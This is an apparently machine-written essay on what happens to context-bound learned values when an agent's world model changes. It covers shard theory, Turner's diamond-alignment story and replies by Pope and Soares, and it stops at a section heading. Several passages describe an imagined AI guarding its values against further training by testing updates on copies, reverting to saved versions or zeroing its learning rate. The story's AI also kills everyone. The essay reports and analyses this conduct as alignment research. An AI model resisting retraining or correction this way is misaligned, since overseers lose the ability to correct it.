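# What happens to context-bound learned values when an agent's world model changes

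## How a learned value can depend on a situation and a concept

People, animals and some artificial agents learn part of what they want through reinforcement. When an action turns out well, whatever led to it becomes more likely the next time. Values learned this way may influence decisions in some situations but not in others, and they concern the world as the agent represented it at the time of learning. The agent represents its situation and predicts consequences using a *world model*, which consists of predictive machinery and concepts. This model improves as the agent keeps learning, and sometimes the improvement changes the model's *ontology*, the set of kinds, objects and variables into which it divides the world. A value that led the agent to pursue one kind of thing must then operate in a model that divides things up differently.

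This is a version of what *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls an ontological crisis, though that paper considers an agent with an explicit numerical goal. The problem is messier for learned values, because nobody wrote them down and many are active only part of the time. Researchers expect one of three outcomes: the value extends to the new world model, the value breaks up, or the agent reinterprets the value through whichever concept it now prefers.

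### Reinforcement and credit assignment

In reinforcement learning an agent acts, receives a reward signal, and changes as a result. Much depends on *credit assignment*, the process that settles which internal computations grow stronger when a reward arrives. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner put credit assignment at the center of shard theory, their 2022 account of how human values form, and one of their examples is a baby who likes juice. As *Shard theory: is it true for humans?*, a later essay that checks the theory against psychology and neuroscience, retells it, the baby learns that grabbing at the juice pouch, moving around to find it and modelling where it might be all help to bring the reward about. Broken into steps, the process runs roughly like this:

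1. Juice reaches the baby's tongue, the first time more or less by luck, and innate circuitry in the brain registers a reward.
2. Credit assignment strengthens the computations that were active shortly before. One of them amounted to "a pouch is in view, so reach for it".
3. The next time a pouch comes into view, that computation is more likely to run. If it leads to juice again, it grows stronger still.
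4. Computations that bring the baby to a pouch, such as crawling round the corner to look for one, now precede reward as well, and credit assignment strengthens them in turn.

The reward strengthened reaching *given a visible pouch*. It did nothing for reaching in an empty room, or for thinking about juice in the bath. The baby therefore acquires an influence on its decisions that is active in situations like the rewarded ones and perhaps in no others. Pope and Turner call such an influence a *shard*. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, gives a social example. A person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward center activates, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. If this happens often enough,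 it produces a shard for friendship.

Credit assignment of this kind is probably crude. *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022), which uses a lollipop instead of juice in the baby example, suggests a rule such as "strengthen whatever ran in the last 30 seconds and was not running just before". Such a rule strengthens many things by accident. Random twitches mostly fade because they do not reliably precede reward, but anything that does can persist. The learner therefore picks up many *proxies*, features that went along with reward during learning, like the bright red disk that a lollipop makes in the visual field. With practice, shards also come to apply more widely. If crying brings a lollipop close enough to see, the crying and the reaching become linked, and the combined shard responds to more situations than either part did alone.

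Shard theory is a research program of uncertain standing. The overview itself rates the theory as unlikely, on priors, to succeed, and acknowledges having no good explanation of why people get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older. *Is it true for humans?* finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but that it leaves out top-down influences in the brain, which may mean that values are learned less locally than Pope and Turner suppose. Human values may then be less tied to particular situations than the juice example suggests. The problem of changing concepts remains even so, because it requires only that some learned values depend on conditions, and most people can name a few such values of their own.

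### Trigger and target

A context-bound value depends on the agent's concepts through its *trigger* and its *target*. The trigger is the internal condition that activates the value, and the target is the thing, as represented in the world model, that the value steers the agent towards. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, a story about training an AI to make diamonds, Turner (2022) imagines a person who wants pretzels only when near a bag of them. The trigger is the perception of a nearby bag, and the target is eating pretzels. Someone who knew only the target would wrongly expect the person to search for pretzels either constantly or never.

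A value's trigger and target can depend on different concepts. In Turner's story, the finished AI has one value for seeing diamonds, which is active when diamonds are nearby, and another for producing diamonds, which is active when the right materials and technology are available. The trigger and target of the first value both depend on the concept of a diamond. Only the target of the second does, so an agent that changed how it classifies industrial equipment might stop producing diamonds even if its concept of a diamond stayed the same.

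A change of concepts can therefore damage a learned value in two ways. If the agent loses the concept that triggers the value, it could still recognize what it used to pursue, but nothing prompts it to do so. If it loses the concept that defines the target, the value still becomes active in the old situations, but the agent has no definite goal to pursue.

### Utility with and without a context

Decision theorists usually describe what an agent wants with a utility function, U(s), which assigns a number to each state of the world s. The agent prefers states with higher numbers. The ranking is the same wherever the agent is.

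A context-dependent utility function, U(s, c), depends on both the state s being evaluated and the situation c in which the agent evaluates it, including the agent's internal condition. An ordinary utility function, U(s), can already express that an umbrella is worth more when it rains, because the rain is part of s. But it can't assign the same outcome a high value when the agent considers it in one place and a low value when the agent considers it in another. If U(s, c) doesn't vary with c, it reduces to U(s).

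The overview of shard theory has a familiar example in people who flip back and forth between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar. Let the two outcomes be an evening of drinking and an evening at home. At a desk in the morning,

U(home, desk) > U(drinking, desk),

and on a bar stool that night,

U(drinking, bar) > U(home, bar).

If the outcomes really are the same two outcomes, no single U(s) satisfies both lines. An agent like this can undo in one context what it spent resources to achieve in another. While at its desk, it also has a reason to control which contexts it will enter later. This is how the overview explains the careful avoidance. The person's other values keep the drinking value inactive by avoiding anything that would activate it.

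Trigger and target fit into this notation. A simple form, ignoring any interaction between values, is

U(s, c) = a₁(c)·v₁(s) + a₂(c)·v₂(s) + …

where each vᵢ scores states by how well they serve the target of one value, and each aᵢ says how active that value is in context c. For the pretzel-eater, a is high beside a bag and close to zero elsewhere. If every aᵢ is zero in some context, U is flat there, and the agent's learned values give it no reason to prefer anything to anything else.

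With n states and k contexts, U(s) consists of n numbers and U(s, c) of n × k. Training visits only some of the contexts, so the remaining numbers depend on how the learner happens to generalize. The overview makes a similar point about a policy that several shards might agree on for their mutual benefit, which it calls "completely undetermined" outside the contexts in which each of them is defined. The agent will still act in those contexts, but its past rewards do not determine how. The agent also describes both s and c in the terms of its world model, so a change in those terms can leave vᵢ, aᵢ, or both without a proper input.

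### Three ways an ontology can change

An *ontology shift* is a change in the divisions that a world model makes. Three kinds matter here.

A concept that a value depends on can turn out to cover two different things. *Rescuing the utility function*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of people who value warmth in the world for its own sake and have always treated the heat of a fireplace and the heat of a chili pepper as the same thing. They then learn that a fire's heat is the disordered motion of particles and that a chili's is something else. They might go on to value both, or the discovery might change how they feel about one of them. According to the entry, the right answer is no longer obvious.

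A kind can drop out of the model, as when a believer concludes that there is no God. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological crisis in humans*, considers this a mild crisis, if it is one at all. He argues that a world of gods, self, other people and dumb matter is not very different from one without gods, and that both are far from a world of microscopic particles. That seems right as a measure of how much the *model* changes, but it may not capture the effect on values. In the discussion under *Which values are stable under ontology shifts?*, one participant objects that for many religious people the worth of other things depends on God's existence, so removing God from the model undermines much else that they value. The harm done by dropping a kind depends on how many values rely on it.

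The agent can also revise its view of itself. Turner lists this among the open problems of his diamond story. An AI that takes itself to be a robot with a body learns to value being near diamonds, then finds out that it is a program running across many machines in a server farm. It is unclear what "near" now means and whether the value still becomes active when it should. Human values have the same structure on Dai's account, since a person can be selfish simply by treating the object labelled SELF in their world model differently from the other objects. The label is convenient as long as it picks out exactly one thing. Kulveit (2025), in *Do not tile the lightcone with your confused ontology*, points out that AI systems need not identify with a single running instance, although they may come to do so because people model them on humans. The self is one of the easier parts of such a system's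 ontology to revise.

These problems can arise without a revolution in physics. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* argues that an agent built to maximize diamonds will probably find a more efficient way to represent them long before it learns anything new about what they are made of, and that a change of representation is enough to cause trouble.

A change in an agent's world model may also affect only some of its values. A shard can respond only to features that the network detects, and the overview distinguishes shards that share feature detectors from shards that have their own. Shards that share detectors all take input from one world model, so revising that model affects all of them at once. A shard with its own detectors has in effect a private ontology, which guides behavior only when that shard is active. Such a shard might keep working as before after the rest of the agent's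 ontology has changed.

### A case with two kinds of stone

A small example can illustrate most of the disagreement. An agent gathers stones and receives a reward for each good one it brings back. Every good stone it has found so far glittered and was a carbon crystal. The agent had no reason to distinguish these two properties, and its world model had a single category, which we can call "bright stone". Then it learns that some cut glass glitters but contains no carbon crystal, and that some unpolished carbon crystals do not glitter.

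The stone-gatherer's past rewards don't determine which property it should now care about, because they fit valuing glitter, valuing carbon crystals, and valuing only glittering carbon crystals. A trainer could have separated these values in advance, but the stone-gatherer had no such training. In Turner's story, the trainers swap other objects in for the diamond and penalize the AI for approaching them, so that it does not learn a proxy such as "go to shiny objects".

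*Extension* is the outcome in which the value keeps steering the agent towards the same thing as before and applies sensibly to the new cases. If the computation that reward strengthened was already keyed to the crystal, and the glitter was only a way of spotting it, the agent will pick up the dull crystals and leave the glass. If the computation was keyed to the glitter, the agent will go to the glass, even if the trainer wanted diamonds. Extension can therefore preserve a value that was wrong from the start.

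*Fragmentation* occurs when one value splits into several that conflict, or persists in some contexts but not in others. The stone-gatherer might come to value glitter and carbon separately, and these two values, which used to agree on every stone, now conflict over a piece of glass. Or it might still collect anything that sparkles while in the field, but care only about crystal structure when planning an expedition.

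*Reinterpretation* is the outcome in which the value survives but a newly favored concept determines what it is about. For example, the agent might now think about stones mostly in chemical terms, because chemistry best predicts their behavior. When it asks itself what it wanted all along, it answers in those terms that it wanted carbon crystals.

Reinterpretation can look just like extension from the outside, since in both cases the agent walks past the glass and picks up the dull crystal. But the two would lead to different behavior if the agent had the same history of rewards and learned optics instead of chemistry. If the value was already about crystals and simply extends, the agent would still pick up the dull ones, whereas under reinterpretation it would pick up the glass.

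When an agent redefines a concept, the new definition also determines how the concept applies to cases the agent has never met. In Arbital's example, a diamond maximizer that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once people describe persons in terms of brain regions and cognitive abilities, their description already implies an answer about chimpanzees, whether or not anyone was thinking of chimpanzees.

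In a simpler failure, the trigger never fires again. Dai's example is a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its utility function takes everyday objects, with their shapes and colors, as input. When a prankster upgrades the robot's world model to modern particle physics, the utility function receives inputs of a type it cannot handle, and the controlling program crashes.

In an agent made of many shards, the same failure would probably be harder to notice, because the agent's other values carry on as before and nothing crashes. The stone-gatherer starts to perceive a carbon lattice with a certain refractive index where it used to perceive a bright stone. The old representation stops becoming active, and a(c) is zero in every context the agent will ever enter. Arbital describes something similar in people who care about warmth and then picture heat as particles bumping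 into one another. The picture calls up no warm feeling, and they may conclude that nothing was ever really warm. That conclusion can be stable, because an agent that has lost all concern for warmth does not want the concern back. Arbital grants that this agent is just as consistent as one that has learned to value moving particles, so consistency alone will not restore the lost value.

Thane Ruthenis comes close to expecting reinterpretation. In discussing which values are stable, Ruthenis writes that when we learned that people are collections of atoms, "we just re-defined what we value", but takes this to show that real values are robust. Nate Soares, who wrote a critical reply to Turner's diamond story, expects something nearer to fragmentation once an agent begins to reflect on its own values. Turner thinks extension is plausible, provided that training ties the value early on to a concept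 the agent keeps using.

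## The view that learned values carry over

Turner argues for extension with a story that follows one imagined AI from its training until its values stop changing. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner asks whether an AI could come to care about diamonds while it is still stupid, then keep caring about them as it grows smart. Turner uses diamonds because they are much simpler than human values. The training counts as a success if the AI ends up making lots of diamonds, even if it does terrible things along the way, and in the story it kills everyone. Turner made up many of the details and thinks advanced AI is more likely to come from language modelling than from the robot training in the story, but defends the general template, in which no step needs a flawless reward signal or a precise definition of a diamond.

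### From a concept to a crude rule

A large network first learns to predict images, text and other data, which gives it a world model before anyone rewards it. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people in simulations. Diamonds appear often in both stages, and some of the people it imitates walk towards diamonds because they want them. Turner expects the network to form a concept of a diamond much like the human one. His expectation relies on the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that very different learners settle on many of the same concepts because of how the world is structured.

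Reinforcement starts only after this. The trainers reward the robot for approaching a diamond in plain view, and the learning algorithm strengthens the computations that led to the approach. Turner argues that the easiest change to this network uses a concept it already has, which gives a rule like "if a diamond is in view, move towards it". A rule about gems or shiny objects might be just as easy to learn, so the trainers penalize the robot for approaching decoys. They can also inspect the network's internal features and adjust the scenes until only the diamond feature separates the good approaches from the bad ones.

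Turner's story depends on doing this early, before the AI knows anything about its training or can plan over many steps. At that stage it can't approach the right objects just to stop the trainers from changing some other value. If it behaves differently around diamonds, its decisions really do respond to diamonds. Turner doesn't need diamonds to be the only thing the AI values, and he expects an occasional mistaken reward to strengthen only an irrelevant habit, such as turning around near walls. John Wentworth objects that trainers' mistakes follow patterns, which the AI could learn to pursue instead.

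### Steering by prototypes

Turner argues that an agent can value diamonds without a precise definition of one, such as how pure the stone must be or which arrangements of atoms count. The robot's approach rule depends on a concept in its neural network, which can be active to any degree. The more strongly "diamond nearby" is active, the more strongly the rule pushes the robot to approach, so the robot heads for typical diamonds. When it later becomes able to plan, it heads for futures that contain typical diamonds, and nobody has had to settle the borderline cases. Turner adds that some people also come to value diamonds without settling those cases.

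This would help the stone-gatherer. Suppose its concept of a bright stone is fully active for glittering carbon crystals and half active for cut glass or dull carbon crystals. After the gatherer learns to tell glitter from carbon, a stone with both is still its best choice. It faces a dilemma only when no such stone is available.

An agent that manufactures diamonds can avoid borderline cases by making typical ones. An agent that cares about persons doesn't choose which beings already exist, so it has to decide how to treat borderline cases such as Arbital's chimpanzee. Steering by prototypes therefore suits diamonds better than it suits many human values. Turner expects such stories to be harder to tell about human values, though still possible.

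A powerful planner might also find something that activates its diamond concept more strongly than any diamond does. Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, gives the example of a network whose diamond concept happens to respond very strongly to plans for growing certain diamond-shaped formations of bacteria on the third Tuesday of the year. He thinks the AI wouldn't grow the bacteria, because values also influence which plans an agent considers, and an agent that understands itself can predict that looking for such a plan won't lead to diamonds. Similarly, a person who likes spending time with friends could search for whatever would best convince their future self that they were doing so, but they don't, because they can foresee that the search would end in daydreaming.

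A commenter asked how searching for a plan that merely appeals to one's values differs from thinking long and hard about what to do. For an agent that considers every possible plan, the two seem the same. Turner was confident that they differ but left the argument to later essays. The reply about bacteria also assumes that the agent's world model still distinguishes diamonds from things that merely activate its diamond concept. An ontology shift could remove that distinction.

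### How reward might protect a concept

The robot next faces harder tasks, such as mazes and simulated chess games, and each success brings it near a diamond and earns a reward. Meanwhile it keeps learning to predict, so its network forms new concepts, some of which may be alien to people and more effective than the concept of a diamond. Turner argues that the diamond concept survives because the robot is using it. Whenever the robot acts on its diamond value and reaches a diamond, credit assignment strengthens the computations responsible, including the diamond concept. Since the diamond value already obtains the reward, a rival concept has little to add. Turner calls this "job security" for the diamond concept and describes its rivals as starved of gradient, the signal that determines how the learning algorithm adjusts the network.

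A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the robot chooses between two corridors and receives a reward of 1 if it takes the one that leads to a diamond. An old concept and a new one both indicate the correct corridor, and the network gives them weights w₁ and w₂. A standard formula for the probability of choosing correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁ + w₂)).

The average reward is p, and training raises each weight in proportion to the slope of p, which is p(1 − p) for both. If both weights start at 0, p is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25. If the old concept already has a weight of 5 when the new one appears, p is about 0.993 and the slope is about 0.0066. The new concept's weight then grows about 38 times more slowly than it would in an untrained network. Both weights increase by the same amounts, so the old concept's weight stays 5 higher.

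The protection depends on the old concept being good enough for the task. In a maze where the old concept gives no guidance and the new one does, p starts at 0.5 again and the new concept gains weight at the full rate. Turner's tasks keep getting harder, so this would probably happen often. This does no harm if the new concepts only help the robot find its way and the old one still represents the goal.

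The calculation also assumes that the old concept stays fixed, but predictive learning could gradually change what activates it. If the robot missed diamonds as a result, it would lose reward and training would correct the change, but only in situations that occur in training. Reward therefore does more to preserve the concept's role in decisions than its content.

A commenter on the story found job security plausible but worried that the agent's own wish to keep its diamond concept might be the only thing stopping a shift towards more alien and more effective concepts. Turner agreed that the mechanism might fail. If it does, nothing protects the diamond concept from being changed by reward before the agent can reflect, and the outcome depends on whether the agent begins to reflect before an alien concept has replaced it. An agent that reflected too late would protect the alien concept just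 as carefully.

A concept could also survive for a reason unrelated to reward. If the concept of a diamond helps the network predict what jewellers and miners do, predictive learning will preserve it whether or not the AI values anything.

### The doubt about path dependence

The argument from job security requires *path dependence*, meaning that what a network learns early affects what it learns later. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines the term more broadly, as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, small changes in training can greatly alter how the final model behaves in unfamiliar situations, and early interventions can be powerful. With low path dependence, Turner's trainers would gain little by teaching the diamond value first.

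In the discussion under *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, a commenter calls path dependence Turner's main tool and doubts that it works in very large networks. As networks grow, each update makes smaller changes, and the network stays in a region where its error is nearly linear in its parameters. The effects of updates roughly add up there, so their order matters little. The commenter admits that larger networks usually train on more data, which might restore path dependence. But Turner's story needs relatively little data at this point, because the network already has a good world model.

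The commenter also questions whether training would build on the value that already works, since any single update strengthens everything that would have contributed to the right result. On this view, large networks generalize well because they resemble an ideal Bayesian learner, which divides its confidence among all the hypotheses that fit the data. Such a learner has no reason to favor the hypothesis it used first. The corridor calculation partly supports the commenter, since each update raises both weights equally. The old concept keeps its advantage only because of the updates it received before the new concept existed. The commenter also suggests a mechanism that would support Turner's view, in which successful parts of a network might take over neighboring parts early on, leaving the unsuccessful ones with less to build on.

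Path dependence would have to preserve the value's target as well. In the story, a rule for walking towards a visible diamond develops into planning a route to one, and later into planning for any diamond in the world model. The commenter points out that this amounts to a claim about ontology shifts, and finds it too good to be true that the ways real training departs from ideal Bayesian learning should be exactly what alignment needs. Turner replies that seeming too good to be true doesn't make something fail, and that effective learning algorithms may well have such properties if the ones in some people do. This reply addresses the commenter's suspicion but gives no evidence about large networks.

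Turner cites one relevant experiment, *Let's Agree to Agree*, which Pope had recommended. The paper found that neural networks learn the examples in common datasets in a similar order, even when their architectures differ. Stronger networks first learn the examples that weaker ones learn, then move on to new ones. Turner takes this as a reason to expect that experiments on existing models will be informative about the early training of more capable ones. The finding may also help trainers predict which concepts a network will have when rewards begin. The experiment did not test whether those concepts keep their influence after better ones arrive.

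### Wider triggers, foresight and a bargain

If the diamond concept survives the change in world model, the diamond value comes to activate in more contexts. Suppose the robot explores a new maze and sees a diamond at the end, which activates the value it already has. It probably expected a diamond when it set out, so the reward also strengthens the value's influence at the start of the maze. Every task ends with a diamond, so the diamond value gains more than any other. In the notation U(s, c), its activation a(c) was high only beside a diamond and is now high in most contexts. The trainers also offer gambles, penalizing the robot for taking two certain diamonds and rewarding it for taking a 50% chance of five. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so the robot learns to pursue larger expected numbers of diamonds.

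It is less clear that the target widens in the way Turner wants. A commenter objected that almost nothing in this training rewards the AI for creating new diamonds, so it might want only to be near diamonds, or even come to dislike distant ones. Turner accepted that the training doesn't directly reward production and that trainers could add such rewards, but expects the wish to acquire diamonds to lead the AI to produce them anyway. Turner compares this to a person thinking it would be cool to build a Dyson swarm, a vast collection of structures around a star, without ever having been rewarded for building one. The comparison shows that people form such wishes, but not how often a learned value spreads in the direction its trainers hoped for.

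As the AI improves at prediction, it has to model itself, because what it sees next depends on what it does, and what it does depends on which of its values are active. It also learns that further training changes those values. When it considers a plan that would weaken its diamond value, it foresees fewer diamonds and rejects the plan. It has better ways to protect itself than a person does. It can test an update on a copy of itself, go back to a saved version, or briefly set its learning rate to zero so that a bad update has no effect.

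This kind of foresight has limits. A commenter described sometimes thinking "don't open this webpage" because it would cause value drift, and then opening it anyway. An ontology shift may be harder to guard against than temptation, because an agent that knew exactly how a discovery would change its concepts would already have made most of the discovery. The agent could let a copy make the discovery first and then examine what the copy wants. But it would have to judge the copy's wants using its own old concepts, which might not be adequate.

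At the end of the story, the AI has separate values for seeing diamonds and for acquiring them. The first might make it stop to look at nearby diamonds and miss a chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. Both values would do better if it acquired the 100 first and looked at the nearby ones afterwards. Turner therefore expects the values to agree on a common policy, in what the story calls a "values handshake". Conflicts between contexts then disappear, and U(s, c) becomes a single U(s) that is active in every context. Turner expects the values to reject any utility function whose results they can foresee to be absurd. They could still accept one whose absurd results they can't foresee, since they need not be very intelligent.

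The commenter who worried about alien concepts also saw a "big hole in the middle" of shard theory. The theory starts with simple reflexes and ends with something like rational agents that negotiate, but doesn't explain how the reflexes become negotiators. Turner thought the hole was somewhat smaller, but still substantial. Soares expects reflection to break up the diamond value during this transition.

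### Pope's argument from many ontologies

Turner argues that one concept can stay in place while the world model changes around it. Pope questions whether a mind has a single ontology, and argues that people and AI systems have a distribution over many possible ontologies and use whichever seems appropriate in the circumstances. For example, a physicist who has learned quantum mechanics can think about wave functions in the laboratory and still think about soup at dinner, because the new way of representing things did not replace the old ones.

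The probability that a mind uses a particular ontology depends on the context. Before a physics course, a student never uses the quantum ontology. Afterwards, the student is likely to use it in the laboratory but almost never at dinner, so values about meals or friends still apply to the same objects as before. Pope adds that such changes happen throughout learning, which gives existing values time to adjust. This would explain why people seldom suffer ontological crises, without assuming that evolution prepared us for discoveries our ancestors never made.

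On this account, each value also has a spread of versions. Pope compares searching for the one true version of a value to looking for the single sample that captures a whole bell curve. A commenter on the diamond story applied a similar idea to the AI, expecting it to develop a huge number of overlapping values, each based on a slightly different concept of a diamond. Such an AI would probably prefer cut and polished stones to giant slabs of pure diamond. A new distinction between kinds of diamond would then do less damage, because some of the AI's values would already favor each side of it.

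Pope's argument works best when a discovery adds a more detailed description of familiar things. Quantum mechanics is a rather easy test, since few people value anything that it shows not to exist. The argument works less well when the new model leaves out a kind of thing that the old one included. People who stop believing in God don't usually keep a second ontology that includes God for use in religious settings, and the values that relied on the old picture may have no context left in which to operate.

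Pope's account is also in tension with the end of Turner's story. A single utility function that is active everywhere has to describe outcomes in terms that apply everywhere. An agent that thinks in everyday terms in one context and quantum terms in another can leave open how the two relate, but the bargain would require it to settle this. Turner's AI therefore gets less protection from having many ontologies as it becomes more coherent.

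### Moral philosophy as a negotiation

An agent that reflects may also adopt new concepts for deciding what is good. Pope describes moral philosophy as the process of using existing values to judge whether to accept such concepts. Pope's example is classical utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall.

The process starts when someone with ordinary values against stealing and killing faces a question that those values do little to answer, such as which charity to support. They look for a principle that helps, and utilitarianism works well. But it also has implications for stealing and killing, and might come to govern those choices too. The old values would then lose influence over decisions they used to guide, which gives the person who holds them a reason to search for cases where the principle and the old values strongly disagree. For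 each conflict, they can change the principle so that it agrees with the old values, restrict it to exclude such cases, or reject it if neither is possible. For example, if utilitarianism recommends killing one patient to save five others, they might keep using it to choose charities but not apply it in hospitals.

If reflection works this way, a new moral concept gains influence only in ways that the agent's old values allow. Pope expects something similar in any sophisticated system trained by reinforcement on complex tasks, because an agent's instrumental reasons for resisting changes to its values aren't specific to humans.

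The vetting is weakest where the agent most needs it. The person turned to utilitarianism because their old values gave little guidance on charities, so those values are also little help in checking its verdicts on charities. Many cases may be like this after an ontology shift. A conflict with an old value can also go unnoticed because the situation doesn't trigger that value. Someone who would never rob a neighbor may feel nothing about a change in accounting rules that has the same effect.

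A commenter on Turner's story raised a real example, wondering whether effective altruists, who use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, had reasoned themselves out of things they once considered both altruistic and effective. Turner thought many of them do distort their values, because it is socially easy to suppress any part of oneself that has no sophisticated argument behind it. But Turner also described a better way to reach the same position, in which a person's empathy, fairness and habit of helping those nearby combine into a concern for people far away. In a third version, social pressure reshapes someone until they sincerely endorse that concern. Only the second person's earlier values supported the change, but all three people might give to the same charity and defend the gift with the same arguments, so an observer who knew only the result couldn't tell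 them apart.

### The robot that finds out it is a server farm

Turner ends the story with five open questions. The last is whether the AI still values being "near" diamonds after it discovers that it runs on a server farm. Turner expects that more thought, and answers to the other four questions, will help resolve this. The commenter who worried about alien concepts considered this question one of the two hard ones.

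The AI might keep using "near" to mean near the robot's body, much as people still stand close to their friends after learning that their thoughts take place in their brains. Pope's account suggests it would do this while moving the robot around. It would probably represent itself as software when planning to take over more servers, and in those contexts nothing would count as bringing a diamond close. This would be fragmentation, with the value active in some of the AI's thinking and missing from the rest. If the AI instead took "near" to mean near any machine that runs it, a diamond in each data center might satisfy the value.

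Most of the AI's other diamond values face the same problem. Acquiring diamonds requires someone to acquire them, and seeing them requires a point of view. Producing diamonds depends least on what the AI believes it is, but it is also the one that training never directly rewarded.

The order of events makes this more serious. Turner expects the change in self-image to come with a jump in the AI's ability to reflect, and in the story that jump happens before the values bargain. Only values that are active at the time take part. If the discovery has stopped the value of being near diamonds from becoming active, the AI may settle on a permanent utility function that leaves that value out.

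## The view that learned values break up under reflection

Turner expects reflection to protect the diamond value, because an agent that understands itself can foresee which plans would weaken that value and reject them. Nate Soares expects reflection to do most of the damage. In his 2022 reply to Turner, Soares argues that an agent which starts to examine its values will find many of them in conflict, and that small differences in how it settles the conflicts will lead to very different results. His argument has four premises:

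1. Training an agent to pursue a goal produces many values that only partly match the goal. Training around diamonds might produce values for glittering things, for stones cut in a certain style, or for being close to a diamond. Tasks that require thought also reward values that have little to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.
2. Many learned values are active only in a narrow range of situations.
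3. When the agent reflects, it has to settle the conflicts among its values, including conflicts between what it wants in one situation and what it wants in another.
4. What the values become is very sensitive to how the agent settles these conflicts.

Soares concludes that we have no reason to expect such an agent to settle on diamonds in particular. He thinks whatever best satisfies the values that emerge will probably not be diamond.

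Turner accepts much of the first premise. He agrees that the AI will develop other values and that the diamond value might not form properly, though he thinks fairly simple changes to the training could fix this. He also asks why the AI would value being near diamonds instead of diamonds, when it could value both. The main disagreement is about what happens when an agent with all these values begins to think about them.

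### Killing near and far

Soares points out that most people care enough about others that they probably couldn't murder a hundred thousand people one by one, yet they could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this might conclude that they should care about people who aren't in front of them, or might equally conclude that they shouldn't care about the people in front of them any more than they care about people in the abstract.

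Suppose a commander gives each life a weight of 1 when the victims are in the same room and 0.01 when they are far away, and that killing 100,000 people would bring a military benefit worth 20,000 on the same scale. The deaths weigh 100,000 face to face, so the commander refuses, but only 1,000 from a distance, so the commander drops the bomb. To become consistent, the commander needs a single weight for both situations. There are several ways to choose one, and the choice can decide whether the commander drops the bomb.

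| How the commander chooses the weight | Weight per life | Weight of 100,000 deaths | Decision in both situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the weight from nearby | 1 | 100,000 | Refuse |
| Keep the weight from a distance | 0.01 | 1,000 | Kill |
| Add the two and halve the sum | 0.505 | 50,500 | Refuse |
| Multiply the two and take the square root | 0.1 | 10,000 | Kill |

The last two rows are both ordinary ways of averaging, but they lead to opposite decisions. Value systematization, the theory that agents simplify their values into a few general principles, predicts a single weight but not which one, because all the candidates are equally simple.

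This kind of conflict can arise when an agent's concepts change, even if they become more accurate. If the commander's world model represents the people in the room as persons and the people in the city as a target, the two decisions concern different kinds of thing and seem consistent. The conflict appears when the commander comes to represent both groups as the same kind of thing.

The commander could also keep both decisions. Many moral and legal codes treat killing a prisoner differently from bombing a city, even when the same number of people die. If the manner of killing is part of the outcome, the two situations have different outcomes, and an ordinary utility function U(s) can rank both. Soares's third premise is then too strong, because an agent can sometimes remove a conflict by deciding that the difference between two situations matters. But that decision may be just as sensitive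 as the choice of a weight.

One commenter on Soares's argument doubted that the example applies to AI. In the commenter's view, human concern for others is patchy because evolution favored people who seemed trustworthy to potential cooperators, and never selected for concern about people as such. If trainers rewarded real concern in an AI, its concern might not be patchy. However, shard theory gives another reason to expect patchy concern, since trainers can reward concern only in the situations they set up.

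Philosophers have studied a similar process called reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023) simulates this method on a computer and argues that people who start from the same place can end up in different equilibria, depending on the details of how they bring principles and cases into alignment. This gives some support to Soares's fourth premise, but the simulated agents adjust judgments rather than learned values, and his argument requires the differences to be large.

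### Which values take part

The result also depends on which values are active while the agent reflects. A commenter on Soares's reply argues that the agent will mostly care about some extension of the few values most closely tied to its reflective thinking, rather than a weighted average of everything it values.

The commenter's example is an urge to eat ice cream whenever you see it, which is very different from believing that eating ice cream is morally valuable in itself. The commenter has this urge but doesn't expect to endorse it after full reflection. They regard it as something like a stray piece of code attached to the mind, which they have to plan around when pursuing the values they do endorse.

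In the notation U(s, c), reflection is one more context, r. If a value's activation a(r) is zero, the value has no effect on how the agent compares possible futures when it reflects, however strongly it guides the agent in other contexts. A diamond value could determine nearly every turn in a maze and still have no influence when the agent considers what to become. The agent knows it has the value but treats this as a fact about its future behavior.

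This argument strengthens Soares's first premise. The commenter expects values for doing science or seeking power to have an advantage because they are tied to the planning machinery that will do the first reflecting. Soares expects demanding tasks to reward these sorts of values. The more thought the training requires, the more it may strengthen values that are active during reflection and unrelated to the trainers' goal.

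Turner accepts part of this. In the discussion under *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, he guesses that a value influences the final outcome roughly in proportion to its strength, if the agent endorses it at all on reflection. He says his own wish to avoid spiders might not appreciably affect the result. He also asks why he should have to justify a value like avoiding spiders when it is simply part of what he wants. Both remarks can be true, because a value that needs no justification can still disappear if it was inactive when the agent made its decision.

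In an interview with Filan (2023), Pope says that people treat some of their dispositions as values and others as mere habits because they have learned preferences about their own preferences. These partly reflect what others encourage in them. For example, someone may want to remain a good person but would happily take a pill that swapped their skill levels in two programming languages. If Pope is right, even a strong urge can stop being treated as a value because other learned preferences don't support it.

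Philosophers disagree about whether to exclude some judgments in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the mainstream view follows John Rawls and admits only considered judgments, those in which our moral capacities are most likely to operate "without distortion". For the commander, this might rule out the horror felt in the room or the detachment felt at a distance, depending on which counts as the distortion. David Lewis held instead that there is no real equilibrium if a theory conflicts with "what we cannot help thinking outside the philosophy room".

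Lewis's test suggests a limit to the commenter's argument that values inactive during reflection lose out. Such a value may become active again later and undo the agent's plans, as when the drinker who resolved to stay sober reaches the bar. People usually can't delete such a value, so they have a reason to make some concession to it. An AI that can edit its own network may be able to delete it instead, so the commenter's argument is stronger for such an AI than for a person.

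### How a value might survive

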